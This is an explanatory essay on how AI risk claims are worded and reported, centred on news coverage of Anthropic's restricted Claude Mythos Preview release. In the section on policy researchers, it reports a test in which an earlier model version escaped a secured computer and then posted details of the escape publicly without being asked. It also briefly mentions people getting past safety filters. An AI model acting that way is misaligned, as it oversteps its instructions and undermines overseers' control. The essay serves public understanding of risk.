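# What "dangerous" means in AI news, and how to make claims about AI risk specific

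## What a claim that an AI system is dangerous leaves open

Companies, officials and journalists often call artificial intelligence (AI) systems dangerous, but the word can mean several things. A writer may mean that a system could cause harm under some conditions, that it probably will cause harm, or only that it did well on a test of some harmful skill. Readers cannot tell which from the word alone, so two people can read the same announcement carefully and reach opposite conclusions.

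Risk analysts had this trouble long before AI was in the news. When the Society for Risk Analysis, their scholarly association, was new, it set up a committee to define "risk". Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the committee worked for four years, then gave up and asked only that each author explain the definition he had chosen. Partly as a joke, Kaplan proposed a "theorem" that half the world's problems come from people using the same words with different meanings. Writing about AI has the same problem. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, found authors using "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although the words have distinct meanings in the engineering fields they come from.

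Most news about a particular AI model's risks begins with a document its developer wrote. In a system card, a developer reports a model's tests, its risks and the decision to release it. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which precautions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review backed by 29 governments, describes the typical framework as a set of if-then commitments. Both documents rely on model evaluations, which are systematic assessments of what a model can do, how easily someone can attack it, or what effects it might have. An evaluator might give the model a hundred hacking exercises and count the successes, or might measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with other tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research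 Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than 100 scientists and officials discussed in May 2026, describes capability evaluations as almost universal but very uneven in rigour, and as a persistently poor guide to what happens outside the laboratory.

A claim that an AI system is dangerous therefore often begins as a test result, and it may never include a probability of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these frameworks, faults one developer for listing the capabilities it tracks without explicitly stating a risk tolerance, the highest probability of a given harm that the company will accept.

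### What the bare sentence omits

On its own, the sentence "this model is dangerous" doesn't tell a reader what the harm is. Adding "to cybersecurity" is still too vague. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) complained that researchers often lump different cyber threats together, even though writing malicious software and finding flaws in other people's software each need their own analysis. The reader also can't tell who would be harmed. Engineers can restrict a risk to a named group, as in an example from the book chapter *Definitions and Terminology*, "risk to inhabitants living within 10 miles of the plant".

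A claim that an AI system is dangerous also leaves open what would cause the harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) separates disasters in which people misuse an AI system, or have an accident with it, from disasters in which the system itself pursues goals that clash with human interests. Misuse requires only a model that hands expert knowledge to someone malicious, whereas a system pursuing its own goals is typically assumed to match or surpass people across a wide range of tasks. These assumptions differ enough that evidence for one scenario does little to support the other. The paper also finds that both those who warn of disaster and those who doubt it use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without making clear whether the words mean different things.

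Calling an AI system dangerous does not indicate how likely the harm is. A writer who adds a likelihood may give only a verbal probability, a word such as "unlikely" that stands for a number. Even a number is hard to interpret without a time frame. One definition of risk in a Hoover Institution paper on quantitative risk analysis is the chance that a system fails within a given time frame. A 1% chance per year, if each year is independent of the others, comes to about 10% over ten years and 63% over a hundred.

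Calling a "model" dangerous leaves open whether the claim is about the model alone or the whole system. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines a model as a program that turns inputs into outputs, and a system as one or more models combined with other parts, such as content filters. A model can be dangerous on its own even if the product built around it is not. The claim also lacks a comparison, and almost any tool is dangerous compared with no tool.

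### One invented model, described five ways

Five terms help clarify most of what such a claim leaves open: capability, hazard, safeguards, risk and marginal risk. To see how they differ, suppose a company builds a model called Heron. In 8 of 10 attempts in the company's laboratory, Heron breaks into a copy of an old type of pump controller that some water utilities still use.

That score measures a capability, which is what a system can do in a test, not what it is likely to do or what people are likely to use it for. Bengio and colleagues include the words "in specific conditions" in their definition. The conditions matter here because the laboratory copy had no operator watching it and no firewall in front of it.

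Heron is also a hazard, meaning something that can cause harm under some conditions, however likely or unlikely that harm is. Safety engineers define a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies that definition to advanced AI. If someone used Heron against a real controller, a town of 50,000 people could lose its water for a day, which makes it a serious hazard by any ordinary standard.

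The company, however, limits access to Heron to 40 security firms it has vetted, logs every session, and runs a filter that blocks requests aimed at equipment the customer does not own. These measures are safeguards, a term that covers the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits a developer places around a model. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) illustrated the effect of safeguards with the ocean, a hazard to everyone, which is very risky to cross in a rowboat but much less so in a liner. They wrote this as risk = hazard / safeguards. Nobody should use the equation for calculations, but it shows that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes, though never zero. They also counted awareness as a safeguard. For example, a utility that knows about the flaw in its controller can disconnect it from the internet.

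Risk is how likely a stated harm is, taken together with how severe it would be. For Kaplan and Garrick, anyone who asks about a risk is asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario $s$, its probability $p$ and its damage $x$, and the risk is the whole set of them:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}$$

A footnote in their paper defines hazard as the same set without the probabilities, $\{(s_i, x_i)\}$. Suppose the scenario for Heron is that someone uses it to stop a town's pumps, the damage is that 50,000 people go without water for a day, and the probability, with the safeguards in place, is 3 in 10,000 per year. Heron is then a serious hazard but a low risk, and a headline writer could honestly report either.

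Official definitions of risk include both likelihood and severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) quotes one from a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for tracking AI risk over time, takes a similar one from the US standards agency NIST. How to combine the two is less settled. One tradition, which *Definitions and Terminology* traces to a 1711 paper by the mathematician De Moivre, multiplies them to get the expected harm. Kaplan and Garrick called the multiplication misleading and preferred to say that "risk is probability and consequence". Heron's expected harm is 3/10,000 × 50,000, or 15 person-days without water a year. A worn pipe with an even chance of cutting off 30 people for a day has the same expected harm, but no town council would treat the two alike. The objection seems right for news about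 AI, because the cases people argue over are mostly rare and severe, and a single product doesn't show either the rarity or the severity.

A list of scenarios is also never complete. Critics of a well-known study of nuclear reactor safety said they were worried about the scenarios its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this criticism and proposed adding an "other" category to the list, with its own probability. That probability is hard to estimate for a new kind of AI model, but leaving out the category amounts to setting it at zero.

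Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to what people could already do without it. Attackers had tools before Heron, so suppose the yearly chance of such an outage was 20 in 10,000 before the release. Attacks involving Heron now account for 3 chances in 10,000, but 2 of those come from attackers who would have succeeded with the older tools. The total therefore rises only to 21 in 10,000, and Heron's marginal risk is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose a thief copies the model and posts it online. The test score is still 8 out of 10 and the hazard is unchanged, but the access limits, logs and filter are gone. If the total climbs to 60 in 10,000, the marginal risk is 40 in 10,000, forty times what it was before the theft.

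Real disputes depend on this baseline. Kapoor and colleagues gave the case of language models that can produce accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. A researcher who considers only that ability will conclude that the models are a danger. Another, who notes that the same information is already on the public internet, may conclude the opposite, even though the two agree on every fact about the models. Their paper sets out six steps for analysing misuse: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, show evidence of marginal risk, ask how easily people could defend against the new risk, and state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of open models (those whose parameters anyone can download) against these steps and found six incomplete. They stressed that this did not make the studies wrong, only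 insufficient on their own to show an added risk.

They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for sexualised fake images of real people, because adapted models let people with no photo-editing skill make images that once took work in Photoshop. Those judgments date from February 2024 and the first is now outdated, which shows why an estimate of marginal risk should come with a date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the developer Anthropic, has significantly increased cyber capabilities, and that scientists expect comparable abilities to spread within months.

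A claim about marginal risk also needs a fixed starting point. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of a slippery slope if developers compare each new model with whatever poorly guarded models are already in circulation. Ten releases like Heron would raise the yearly chance of an outage from 20 to 30 in 10,000, but if each release were compared with the one before, each developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of 1 in 10,000.

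### Vagueness, ambiguity and context

Definitions help with some misunderstandings and not with others, because the misunderstandings have different sources.

"Dangerous" has no sharp boundary. If Heron is dangerous at 8 successes out of 10, a model that manages 7 is presumably dangerous too, and so on down, with no obvious score at which the word stops applying. Careful writing can have the same problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises developers to look for "substantial" increases in risk and defines the word as "something greater than detectable", which sets a minimum but doesn't specify how much greater. Numerical definitions can also be vague. In an example from Khlaaf, the likelihood rating "occasional" runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, a hundredfold range.

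The most ambiguous word in this field is "safe", which has several distinct meanings. Khlaaf found that some AI researchers use "safety" for the prevention of accidents and others for alignment, the effort to make a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Safety engineers call a system safe if it does not harm people, property or the natural environment, even when it works exactly as its makers intended. If a security firm asks Heron to break into a controller and Heron does so, the model has done what its user wanted, but an engineer would still call the result unsafe if the pumps stop. "Risk" is also ambiguous, since in finance it may refer to uncertainty about returns. A 2019 European Union regulation on food safety even mentions "the ambiguity in the public perception of the difference between hazard and risk", according to *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*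 (Maxim, Mazzocchi and colleagues, 2021).

Context can also cause disagreement. Two people may agree on what "dangerous" means and where its boundary lies, but still disagree about a system because they have different people or standards in mind. Heron is dangerous to a town that runs the old controller but not, in this respect, to one that has replaced it. An insurer may accept a yearly chance of 3 in 10,000 that is far too high for a regulator whose limit is 1 in a million. The judgment also depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick gave the example of a man in Los Angeles whose enemies had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching into it carried no risk, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky.

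Each problem needs a different remedy. A number can fix vagueness, and so can a capability threshold, which is a defined level of ability at which a safety framework requires stronger precautions. Neither fixes ambiguity, because the reader may still misunderstand which kind of danger is meant. To fix that, the writer has to say which meaning of "dangerous" applies. When the meaning depends on context, the writer also has to name the people and the standard involved.

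### The checklist

A claim of danger has to specify these items before two readers can be sure they are discussing the same thing. Items 1 to 3 describe the scenario, item 4 describes the damage it would cause, and items 5 and 6 cover its probability. Items 7 and 8 state the conditions under which the other answers hold.

1. What harm? An outcome, such as a day without water, and not a field, such as "cyber".
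2. To whom? The people, organisations or places that would suffer it.
3. Caused by whom or what? A misuser, an accident or the system itself.
4. How severe? Deaths, injuries, money or time lost, in stated amounts.
5. How likely? A probability or a range, with a note of who estimated it.
6. Over what period? Per year, for example, or over the life of the model.
7. With which safeguards? The bare model, the product as sold, or a stolen copy.
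8. Compared with what? No tool at all, a search engine, or the models already available on a given date.

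## How a restricted release came to be reported as "too dangerous to release"

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it to about 50 organisations. Within a day, news outlets were reporting that the company thought the model too dangerous to release. Nine weeks later Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale. Nothing the company published in April implies that the danger had passed or had never been real, though people who had read only the headlines could have concluded either.

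### What Anthropic wrote in April

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the reasons for the decision in its opening pages. In testing, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws a program's developers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Engineers call this skill dual-use because defenders can use it to find and repair flaws, and attackers can use it to break in. Anthropic wrote that with broad access the skill could "accelerate offensive exploitation", so it started with a small number of partners who would use the model for defence.

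The programme for these partners is called Project Glasswing. According to its launch page, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside organisations joined at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use of the model. The aim was to give defenders a head start. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), a technical post by Anthropic staff, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues expected language models to favour defenders in the long run, but thought attackers might gain first if developers released such models carelessly.

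A footnote in the system card adds that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy is Anthropic's safety framework, so the company chose to hold the model back when no capability threshold in the framework required it to. A reader who hears that a model is too dangerous to release may well assume instead that it failed an official test.

The card also appears to contradict the headlines, because Anthropic's overall conclusion in it is that catastrophic risks "remain low". That conclusion covers four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models whose behaviour departs from what their developer intended, and AI that speeds up research enough to threaten international security. Hacking by misusers is covered in a separate chapter instead. Anthropic could therefore be right both to call the four risks low and to withhold the model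 over hacking.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in more than one sense. In the safety framework, it refers to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic uses a much lower threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage. A computer attack could meet the second threshold without coming near the first. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) used the word for such an attack, saying that a successful attack on a new partner's code "could be catastrophic" and that, for most partners, a major one could affect more than 100 million people. Someone who remembered "catastrophic risks remain low" from April might think the company had changed its mind about the risk, when it was only using the word in a broader sense.

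### Whether Anthropic said "too dangerous"

The phrase "too dangerous to release" doesn't appear in Anthropic's written explanations of the decision, whether on the Project Glasswing page, in the system card pages that cover the release or in the chapter on hacking tests. Anthropic uses "dangerous" twice on the Glasswing page, both times with a qualification. It describes AI models' hacking skills as dangerous "in the wrong hands" and says it needs safeguards that can block the model's "most dangerous outputs".

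Staff who spoke to reporters mostly said similar things. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for such risks, described Mythos Preview to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) as "extremely autonomous", with the skills of an advanced security researcher. Guillaume Princen, who handles Anthropic's relations with technology firms, told AFP that the model was "beginning to outstrip human capabilities in the cyber world", according to TechCentral.ie (2026). Researchers in the launch video may have gone a little further. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* paraphrases them as saying that Mythos is more dangerous because it reasons better, which compares it with earlier models but doesn't address whether to release it.

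If an Anthropic employee used the phrase, it was most likely in an interview with the technology site VentureBeat. The AI Daily Brief's *Should We Be Scared of Anthropic's Mythos?* (2026) lists a VentureBeat headline that attributes "too dangerous to release" to Anthropic, and the site had interviewed Newton Cheng, who leads the company's cyber testing. But the remark that Fast Company Middle East took from that interview is about the "fallout" for economies, public safety and national security, and it matches a sentence on the Glasswing page. An employee may still have said "too dangerous" aloud somewhere, but Anthropic did not give that phrase as its reason in the documents that explain the decision, and the reports that attribute it to Anthropic paraphrase the company without quoting a speaker.

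"Too dangerous to release" is a defensible paraphrase. A company that withholds a model because attackers could misuse it, and says it needs better safeguards first, does think the model is too dangerous to release for the time being. Anthropic itself wrote that the fallout "could be severe". The problem is what the paraphrase omits, starting with the condition about safeguards.

### What the retellings dropped

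Anthropic's account answered five of the checklist's eight questions, at least roughly. The harm was hijacked systems, disrupted operations and stolen data, and the possible victims included hospitals, energy suppliers and government agencies. The cause was people misusing the model, and the missing safeguards were ones that could block its worst outputs. The comparison was with skilled human hackers and with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. Anthropic gave no figures for the severity or likelihood of the harm and no period over which it might happen, so reporters can't be blamed for leaving these out.

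Some reports kept more detail than others. Axios wrote that Anthropic was refusing a public release "until there are safeguards to control its most dangerous capabilities", so its readers learned at once that the decision could change. *Why Anthropic’s most powerful AI model Mythos Preview is too dangerous* (Davies, 2026), a Euronews article, has no qualification in its headline, but the text names cybercriminals and spies as the likely misusers and later quotes the company on safeguards. *Anthropic says new AI model too dangerous for public release* (2026), a news report reposted on QOSHE, opens by calling the model too dangerous "for the general public at this stage". "At this stage" suggests that the restriction may be temporary. "For the general public" is ambiguous, because the public could be the people at risk or the people who can't be trusted with the model. Anthropic meant mainly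 the second.

Specialists shortened the claim too. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the decision to the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws, which is accurate but incomplete. Wiblin (2026) opened the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *How scary is Claude Mythos?* by telling listeners that Anthropic had built an AI able to break into "almost any computer on Earth" and that releasing it "would just cause too much harm". This overstated both what the tests had shown and how certain the harm was. The technical post by Carlini and colleagues is more limited, reporting exploits for every major operating system and browser "when directed by a user to do so", from tests that ran in isolated containers. According to the system card, the model also couldn't complete a simulated attack on industrial control equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured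 and updated test environment.

The table compares the five answers Anthropic gave with the opening lines of these accounts and of Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Several of the articles include some of the missing answers further down, but many people read only the opening.

| Account | Wording of the verdict | Kept in the opening | Dropped from the opening |
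|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | no public release "until there are safeguards" | safeguards | specific harm, victims, misusers, comparison |
| Davies | "too dangerous for public release" | misusers | specific harm, victims, safeguards, comparison |
| QOSHE | "too dangerous for the general public at this stage" | a hint that the verdict is temporary | all five |
| Schneier on Security | "too dangerous to release to the public" | the skill behind the decision | all five |
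| Wiblin | "too dangerous to release to the public" | the skill, without its limits | all five |
| Scientific American | "too dangerous to release publicly" | the attribution to Anthropic | all five |

Other outlets used the phrase "too powerful". Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026) attributed it to the company, and a BBC podcast, The Global Story's *Mythos* (2026), used it in its title and "too dangerous" in its description. The phrases differ in meaning, since a powerful model behind strong safeguards may pose little risk. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) used neither phrase, and its headline reports only what the company did.

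Even "withholds" suggests that Anthropic had planned a general release. Graham told Axios that the company "never formally planned" to make this version generally available. It had tested the model internally and with a smaller group, and chose the limited launch after their feedback. His account doesn't fit very well with the more dramatic story of a company that finished a product and then held it back out of fear.

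A new context can also change what a quotation seems to be about. The Glasswing page warns of severe "fallout" if capabilities like those of Mythos spread to developers who are not committed to using them safely. In *Scientific American*, the same words directly follow a paragraph about the refusal to release Mythos, so a reader would naturally take them as a forecast of what releasing that one model would do. *Fast Company Middle East* kept the original meaning by introducing the quotation as a remark about future models.

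### What different readers concluded

Financial institutions reacted within days. German banks said they were consulting the authorities and cyber experts about the risks, and the Bank of England said that testing of AI risks had intensified after Mythos appeared, according to *Scientific American*. JPMorganChase had already joined Project Glasswing as a partner. A data leak in March revealed that Anthropic was working on the model, and Davies reports that cybersecurity shares slumped on the rumours that month, before the April headlines. These reports don't show that banks or investors were responding to the words "too dangerous" rather than to the model's hacking skills.

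Security specialists disagreed, largely about what to compare the model with. Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech who advised two US presidents, told *Scientific American* that many of his colleagues saw it as "pretty much more of the same". He thought defenders should take it seriously but expected far less harm than in the worst-case scenarios. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called it "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the developer Willison found the security risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off for giving trusted teams more time. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

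Others thought the danger predated Mythos. An expert told Fortune (2026) that anybody with a computer could now develop powerful offensive tools quickly and without much expertise. A separate report that QOSHE reposted found that most analysts agreed AI hacking had reached a "dangerous tipping point" and that models already on public sale could carry out sophisticated attacks. The experience of people who maintain widely used software fits this view. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system. He had long received worthless AI-written bug reports, but about a month before, "the world switched" and they became good. If existing models were already this capable, Mythos Preview added less risk than the headlines implied. The specialists who played it down and those who were alarmed may have disagreed less about Mythos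 than about what earlier models could already do.

Lawyers drew broader conclusions. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis on a law and policy site, starts from the premise that Anthropic "deemed" Mythos too dangerous for public release. It argues for binding governance of new AI capabilities, help for poorly funded organisations and a strategy for sharing access with allied countries. It also points out that at least one group had already got into Mythos without permission, through one of Anthropic's vendors, so the access limits were weaker in practice than on paper. A column published by the law firm Paul, Weiss argues that the arrival of a model "too powerful for public release" is reason enough to discard the idea that AI is a bubble. That conclusion relies much more on the headline than on the system card, since a model can be very good at hacking while its industry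 is still overvalued.

Policy researchers also disagreed about what kind of danger Anthropic had announced. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, urged policymakers to look beyond misuse by hackers to the possibility of people losing control of AI systems. The system card describes a relevant test, in which an earlier version of the model followed an instruction to escape from a secured computer, then posted details of how it had done so on public websites without being asked. Anthropic noted that this was not a full escape, because the computer was separate from the one running the model. The company gave the model's hacking skills as the main reason for limiting access and did not cite this incident. Someone who knew only that Mythos was "too dangerous" could not have told which danger was meant.

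Anthropic said it had been briefing US officials on Mythos's offensive and defensive abilities. Just Security wrote that several federal agencies, including the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, were trying out the model's defensive uses despite a presidential order to stop using Anthropic's products. The testing centre also announced an agreement with three more companies to evaluate models before release. Just Security cited reports that the White House was considering an executive order to vet new models, and that the administration opposed Anthropic's plan to admit another 70 organisations. It inferred from these moves that Mythos had changed the administration's approach. The timing makes this plausible, but the White House had not said so.

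Some analysts saw the limited release mainly as marketing. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* accepted that the hacking risk mattered but suggested two further motives. Anthropic probably lacked the computing capacity to serve the model widely, and it might want to keep its best work from competitors. The first motive has some support, because a leaked draft of the announcement obtained by *Fortune* described the model as very expensive to run, and the launch price was five times that of Opus 4.6. The second is mostly speculation, since two competitors, Google and Microsoft, were among the partners with access. The system card attributes the decision "largely" to hacking skills, so a headline that gives danger as the only reason rules out others that the card leaves open.

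### The GPT-2 precedent

Many of these readers had seen something similar before. In February 2019 OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news, and withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). The Decoder's account begins by attributing the quoted phrase "too dangerous to release" to OpenAI, then gives the company's stated reasons, which were remarkable progress in generating text and concerns about potential misuse. Those concerns were about a hazard and the people who might exploit it. The quoted phrase adds a verdict, and writers in 2026 remembered the verdict.

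OpenAI changed course in May 2019 and began a staged release of GPT-2, publishing larger and larger versions until the full model came out in November. The harms OpenAI had feared did not appear, perhaps partly because other developers' models had become available by then. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the staged release had helped much, because others could easily replicate the work, but thought it might set a useful precedent. For several years it did not, and developers settled on testing models, adding safeguards and then releasing them.

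The comparison between Mythos and GPT-2 was hard to avoid because some of the same people were involved. *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was OpenAI's research director in 2019 and insisted then that the world needed time to prepare. Jack Clark, who handled the communications over GPT-2 as OpenAI's policy director, also went on to co-found Anthropic. To anyone inclined to doubt the company, they seemed to be repeating their earlier warning.

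Writers used the GPT-2 precedent in different ways. Understanding AI said the fear over GPT-2 had been overblown but that Anthropic made a credible case this time. The Decoder stressed that the concern in 2019 was about what people might do with passable text, whereas in 2026 Anthropic could point to real software flaws that decades of human review had missed. *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* said that far more powerful models had followed GPT-2 "without unleashing Armageddon", but allowed that Amodei might be right this time.

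GPT-2's uneventful release is weak evidence against the warning about Mythos. The feared harms were different, and when a harm doesn't appear, the warning may have been wrong, the delay may have worked, or a small risk may not have come about. The episode does show that a label can stay in use after the conditions that prompted it have changed. OpenAI had moved to a staged release within three months, but seven years later writers were still describing GPT-2 as a model once declared too dangerous.

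### The release of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's position also changed within three months. From the start it had said that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally but wanted to offer "Mythos-class" models widely once it had the right safeguards. On 22 May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) repeated that the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks was a primary reason for the limited rollout. On 2 June, when Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general access.

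One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), when a user asks for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, or tries to copy the model's abilities into another one, the request goes automatically to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic considers this weaker model unable to complete such tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had also attacked its own filters extensively to see whether people could get around them. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the filters were deliberately cautious at launch and would also divert some legitimate scientific and security work.

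On the same day, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but *Behold Mythos!* lists safety classifiers, the programs that detect risky requests, as a feature of Fable 5 only. The public and restricted products therefore had the same underlying capability and differed in their safeguards and in who could use them.

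Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale, and Anthropic's April decision to restrict it had always depended on safeguards. The later public release could still look like a reversal to a reader who remembered the April headlines, and Axios came close to calling it one when it wrote that Anthropic had gone from deeming "this model" so disruptive that no existing safeguards would do to releasing a public version. "Too dangerous" had described a model without adequate safeguards in the spring of 2026, so once the safeguards changed, people had to judge the new product separately.

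It is unclear whether the new safeguards were good enough. The evidence for them at launch came mainly from Anthropic, which had written only a week earlier that they did not yet exist. The company may have finished the work in that week, its June post may already have been out of date, or it may have accepted more risk than it had seemed willing to before. These explanations warrant different degrees of trust, but "safe enough to release" hides the difference, just as "too dangerous" did.

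Two days after Fable 5 came out, Fortune (2026) still reported that Anthropic had held back its Mythos-class models partly because it said the technology was "too dangerous to release". The story was about users who objected that the company was quietly downgrading some of their requests. They were objecting to the same safeguards that had made a public release possible. The US government later issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By 6 October Anthropic was advertising three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals, with fewer blocking filters and a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

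## Why specialists, officials and the public read the same risk words differently

The experts who disagreed about Claude Mythos Preview had much the same information. Some of their disagreement was about facts, but readers also define words such as "safe" and "catastrophic" differently. Many people don't separate a hazard from a risk unless someone explains the difference. Others understand the difference but still care about things that a probability and a death toll leave out.

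### What "safety" means in different fields

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes two competing ideas of the field. Under what it calls the Safety Conception, research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any kind of harm from AI systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophes that future systems might cause. Work on biased algorithms or leaks of private data clearly belongs to AI safety under the Safety Conception but is marginal under the Catastrophic Conception.

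The same text can contain both ideas. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which defines the field as preventing "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences" and then says that it is particularly concerned with existential risks. They explain this with a distinction from philosophy between people's manifest concept, which is the one they think they are using, and their operative concept, which is the one that guides how they apply a word. Many AI safety researchers would probably endorse the Safety Conception if asked, but in practice they often follow the narrower Catastrophic one. The evidence for this is mostly quotations from papers, websites and mission statements, which show that influential people use the narrow sense but not how common it is.

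Suppose the company behind Heron, the invented hacking model from the first section, announces that its safety team found no serious problems. Readers can reasonably understand this in two ways. Someone who holds the Catastrophic Conception will take it to mean that the team found no way for Heron to cause mass casualties, while someone who holds the Safety Conception may assume that the team also checked for bias and privacy leaks, and will feel misled if Heron later reveals customers' addresses.

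Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to adopt the Safety Conception. They argue that it explains what accepted research topics have in common, and that it would do more to reduce harm because the boundaries of a field affect which research gets priority and which experts governments listen to. They may be right about funding and policy, but in a headline this broad definition makes "safe" even vaguer, because the writer could be ruling out any of a dozen harms.

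They also discuss an Engineering Conception, which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of identifying hazards, estimating their likelihood and trying to reduce the total risk. They object that it would exclude useful work that doesn't use engineering methods, such as philosophical arguments about the goals of advanced AI and proposals to license large models. A safety engineer may still expect a claim that a model is "safe" to rest on a hazard analysis, which the person making the claim may not have considered.

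Words for severity cause similar trouble. Swoboda and colleagues found that people on both sides of the debate mix up "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential". They cite a 2023 article in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio appears to use all three as synonyms, with human extinction as the worst outcome. They also cite Aidan Gomez, who thinks the focus on existential risk is misplaced and who switched between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". "Long-term" describes when a harm would happen, so it could apply to a mild risk and might not apply to an existential one.

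"Existential" has a broader meaning in philosophy than in most of the AI debate. The philosopher Toby Ord includes the permanent collapse of civilisation and dystopias from which humanity could never recover, even if people survive. Swoboda and colleagues propose using the word mainly for extinction, because that is what most people in the debate are discussing. Someone who follows their proposal could call the existential risk from AI low while thinking a permanent dystopia quite likely, and a reader using Ord's definition would conclude that the writer considers extinction and dystopia both unlikely. "Catastrophic" can have a precise threshold, as in Anthropic's regulatory definition, but the threshold only helps readers who know which definition applies.

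Computer scientists also distinguish "safety" from "security". Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding deliberate attacks. They compare the two to problems in sending a message. If noise garbles the message, a checksum (a short number calculated from the message) will reveal the damage. But an eavesdropper who alters the message can also recalculate the checksum, so the sender needs cryptography. Similarly, a self-driving car can be safe in normal traffic but insecure because someone could hack it remotely, and a medical AI system can protect its data well but be unsafe because it is biased.

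Officials don't always use the words this way. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety problem. Their own definitions also leave a gap that matters for news about hacking models. If a criminal tricks Heron into ignoring its filter, that is a security failure because the AI system itself was attacked. If a thief runs a copy with no filter and uses it to attack a waterworks, the harm is deliberate, but nobody has attacked Heron and Heron has not malfunctioned, so the case fits neither definition. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that misuse is hard to classify. A company could therefore truthfully report that its model is secure and behaves as intended, even if the model makes waterworks easier to attack.

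### When readers take a hazard for a risk

In food safety, the difference between a hazard and a risk is mainly exposure. A poison in a sealed jar is a hazard, but it harms nobody until someone opens the jar. The distinction is simple, but *Food Risk Analysis* describes it as having "always been problematic" since the terms entered food safety rules more than 20 years ago.

Maxim and colleagues reviewed the research for the European Food Safety Authority and found very little on how the public understands the two words. Their database search found no studies of the public. Outside experts and people who commented on a draft suggested the few studies they discuss, which may not be representative.

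In one of these studies, by Young and colleagues, a small group of undergraduates treated "hazardous", "risky" and "dangerous" as synonyms. In a later online experiment with a broader sample, Wiedemann and colleagues found that more than 80% of respondents did not distinguish between hazard and risk. People could tell the difference once the researchers supplied the missing information, which suggests that most readers just need an explanation.

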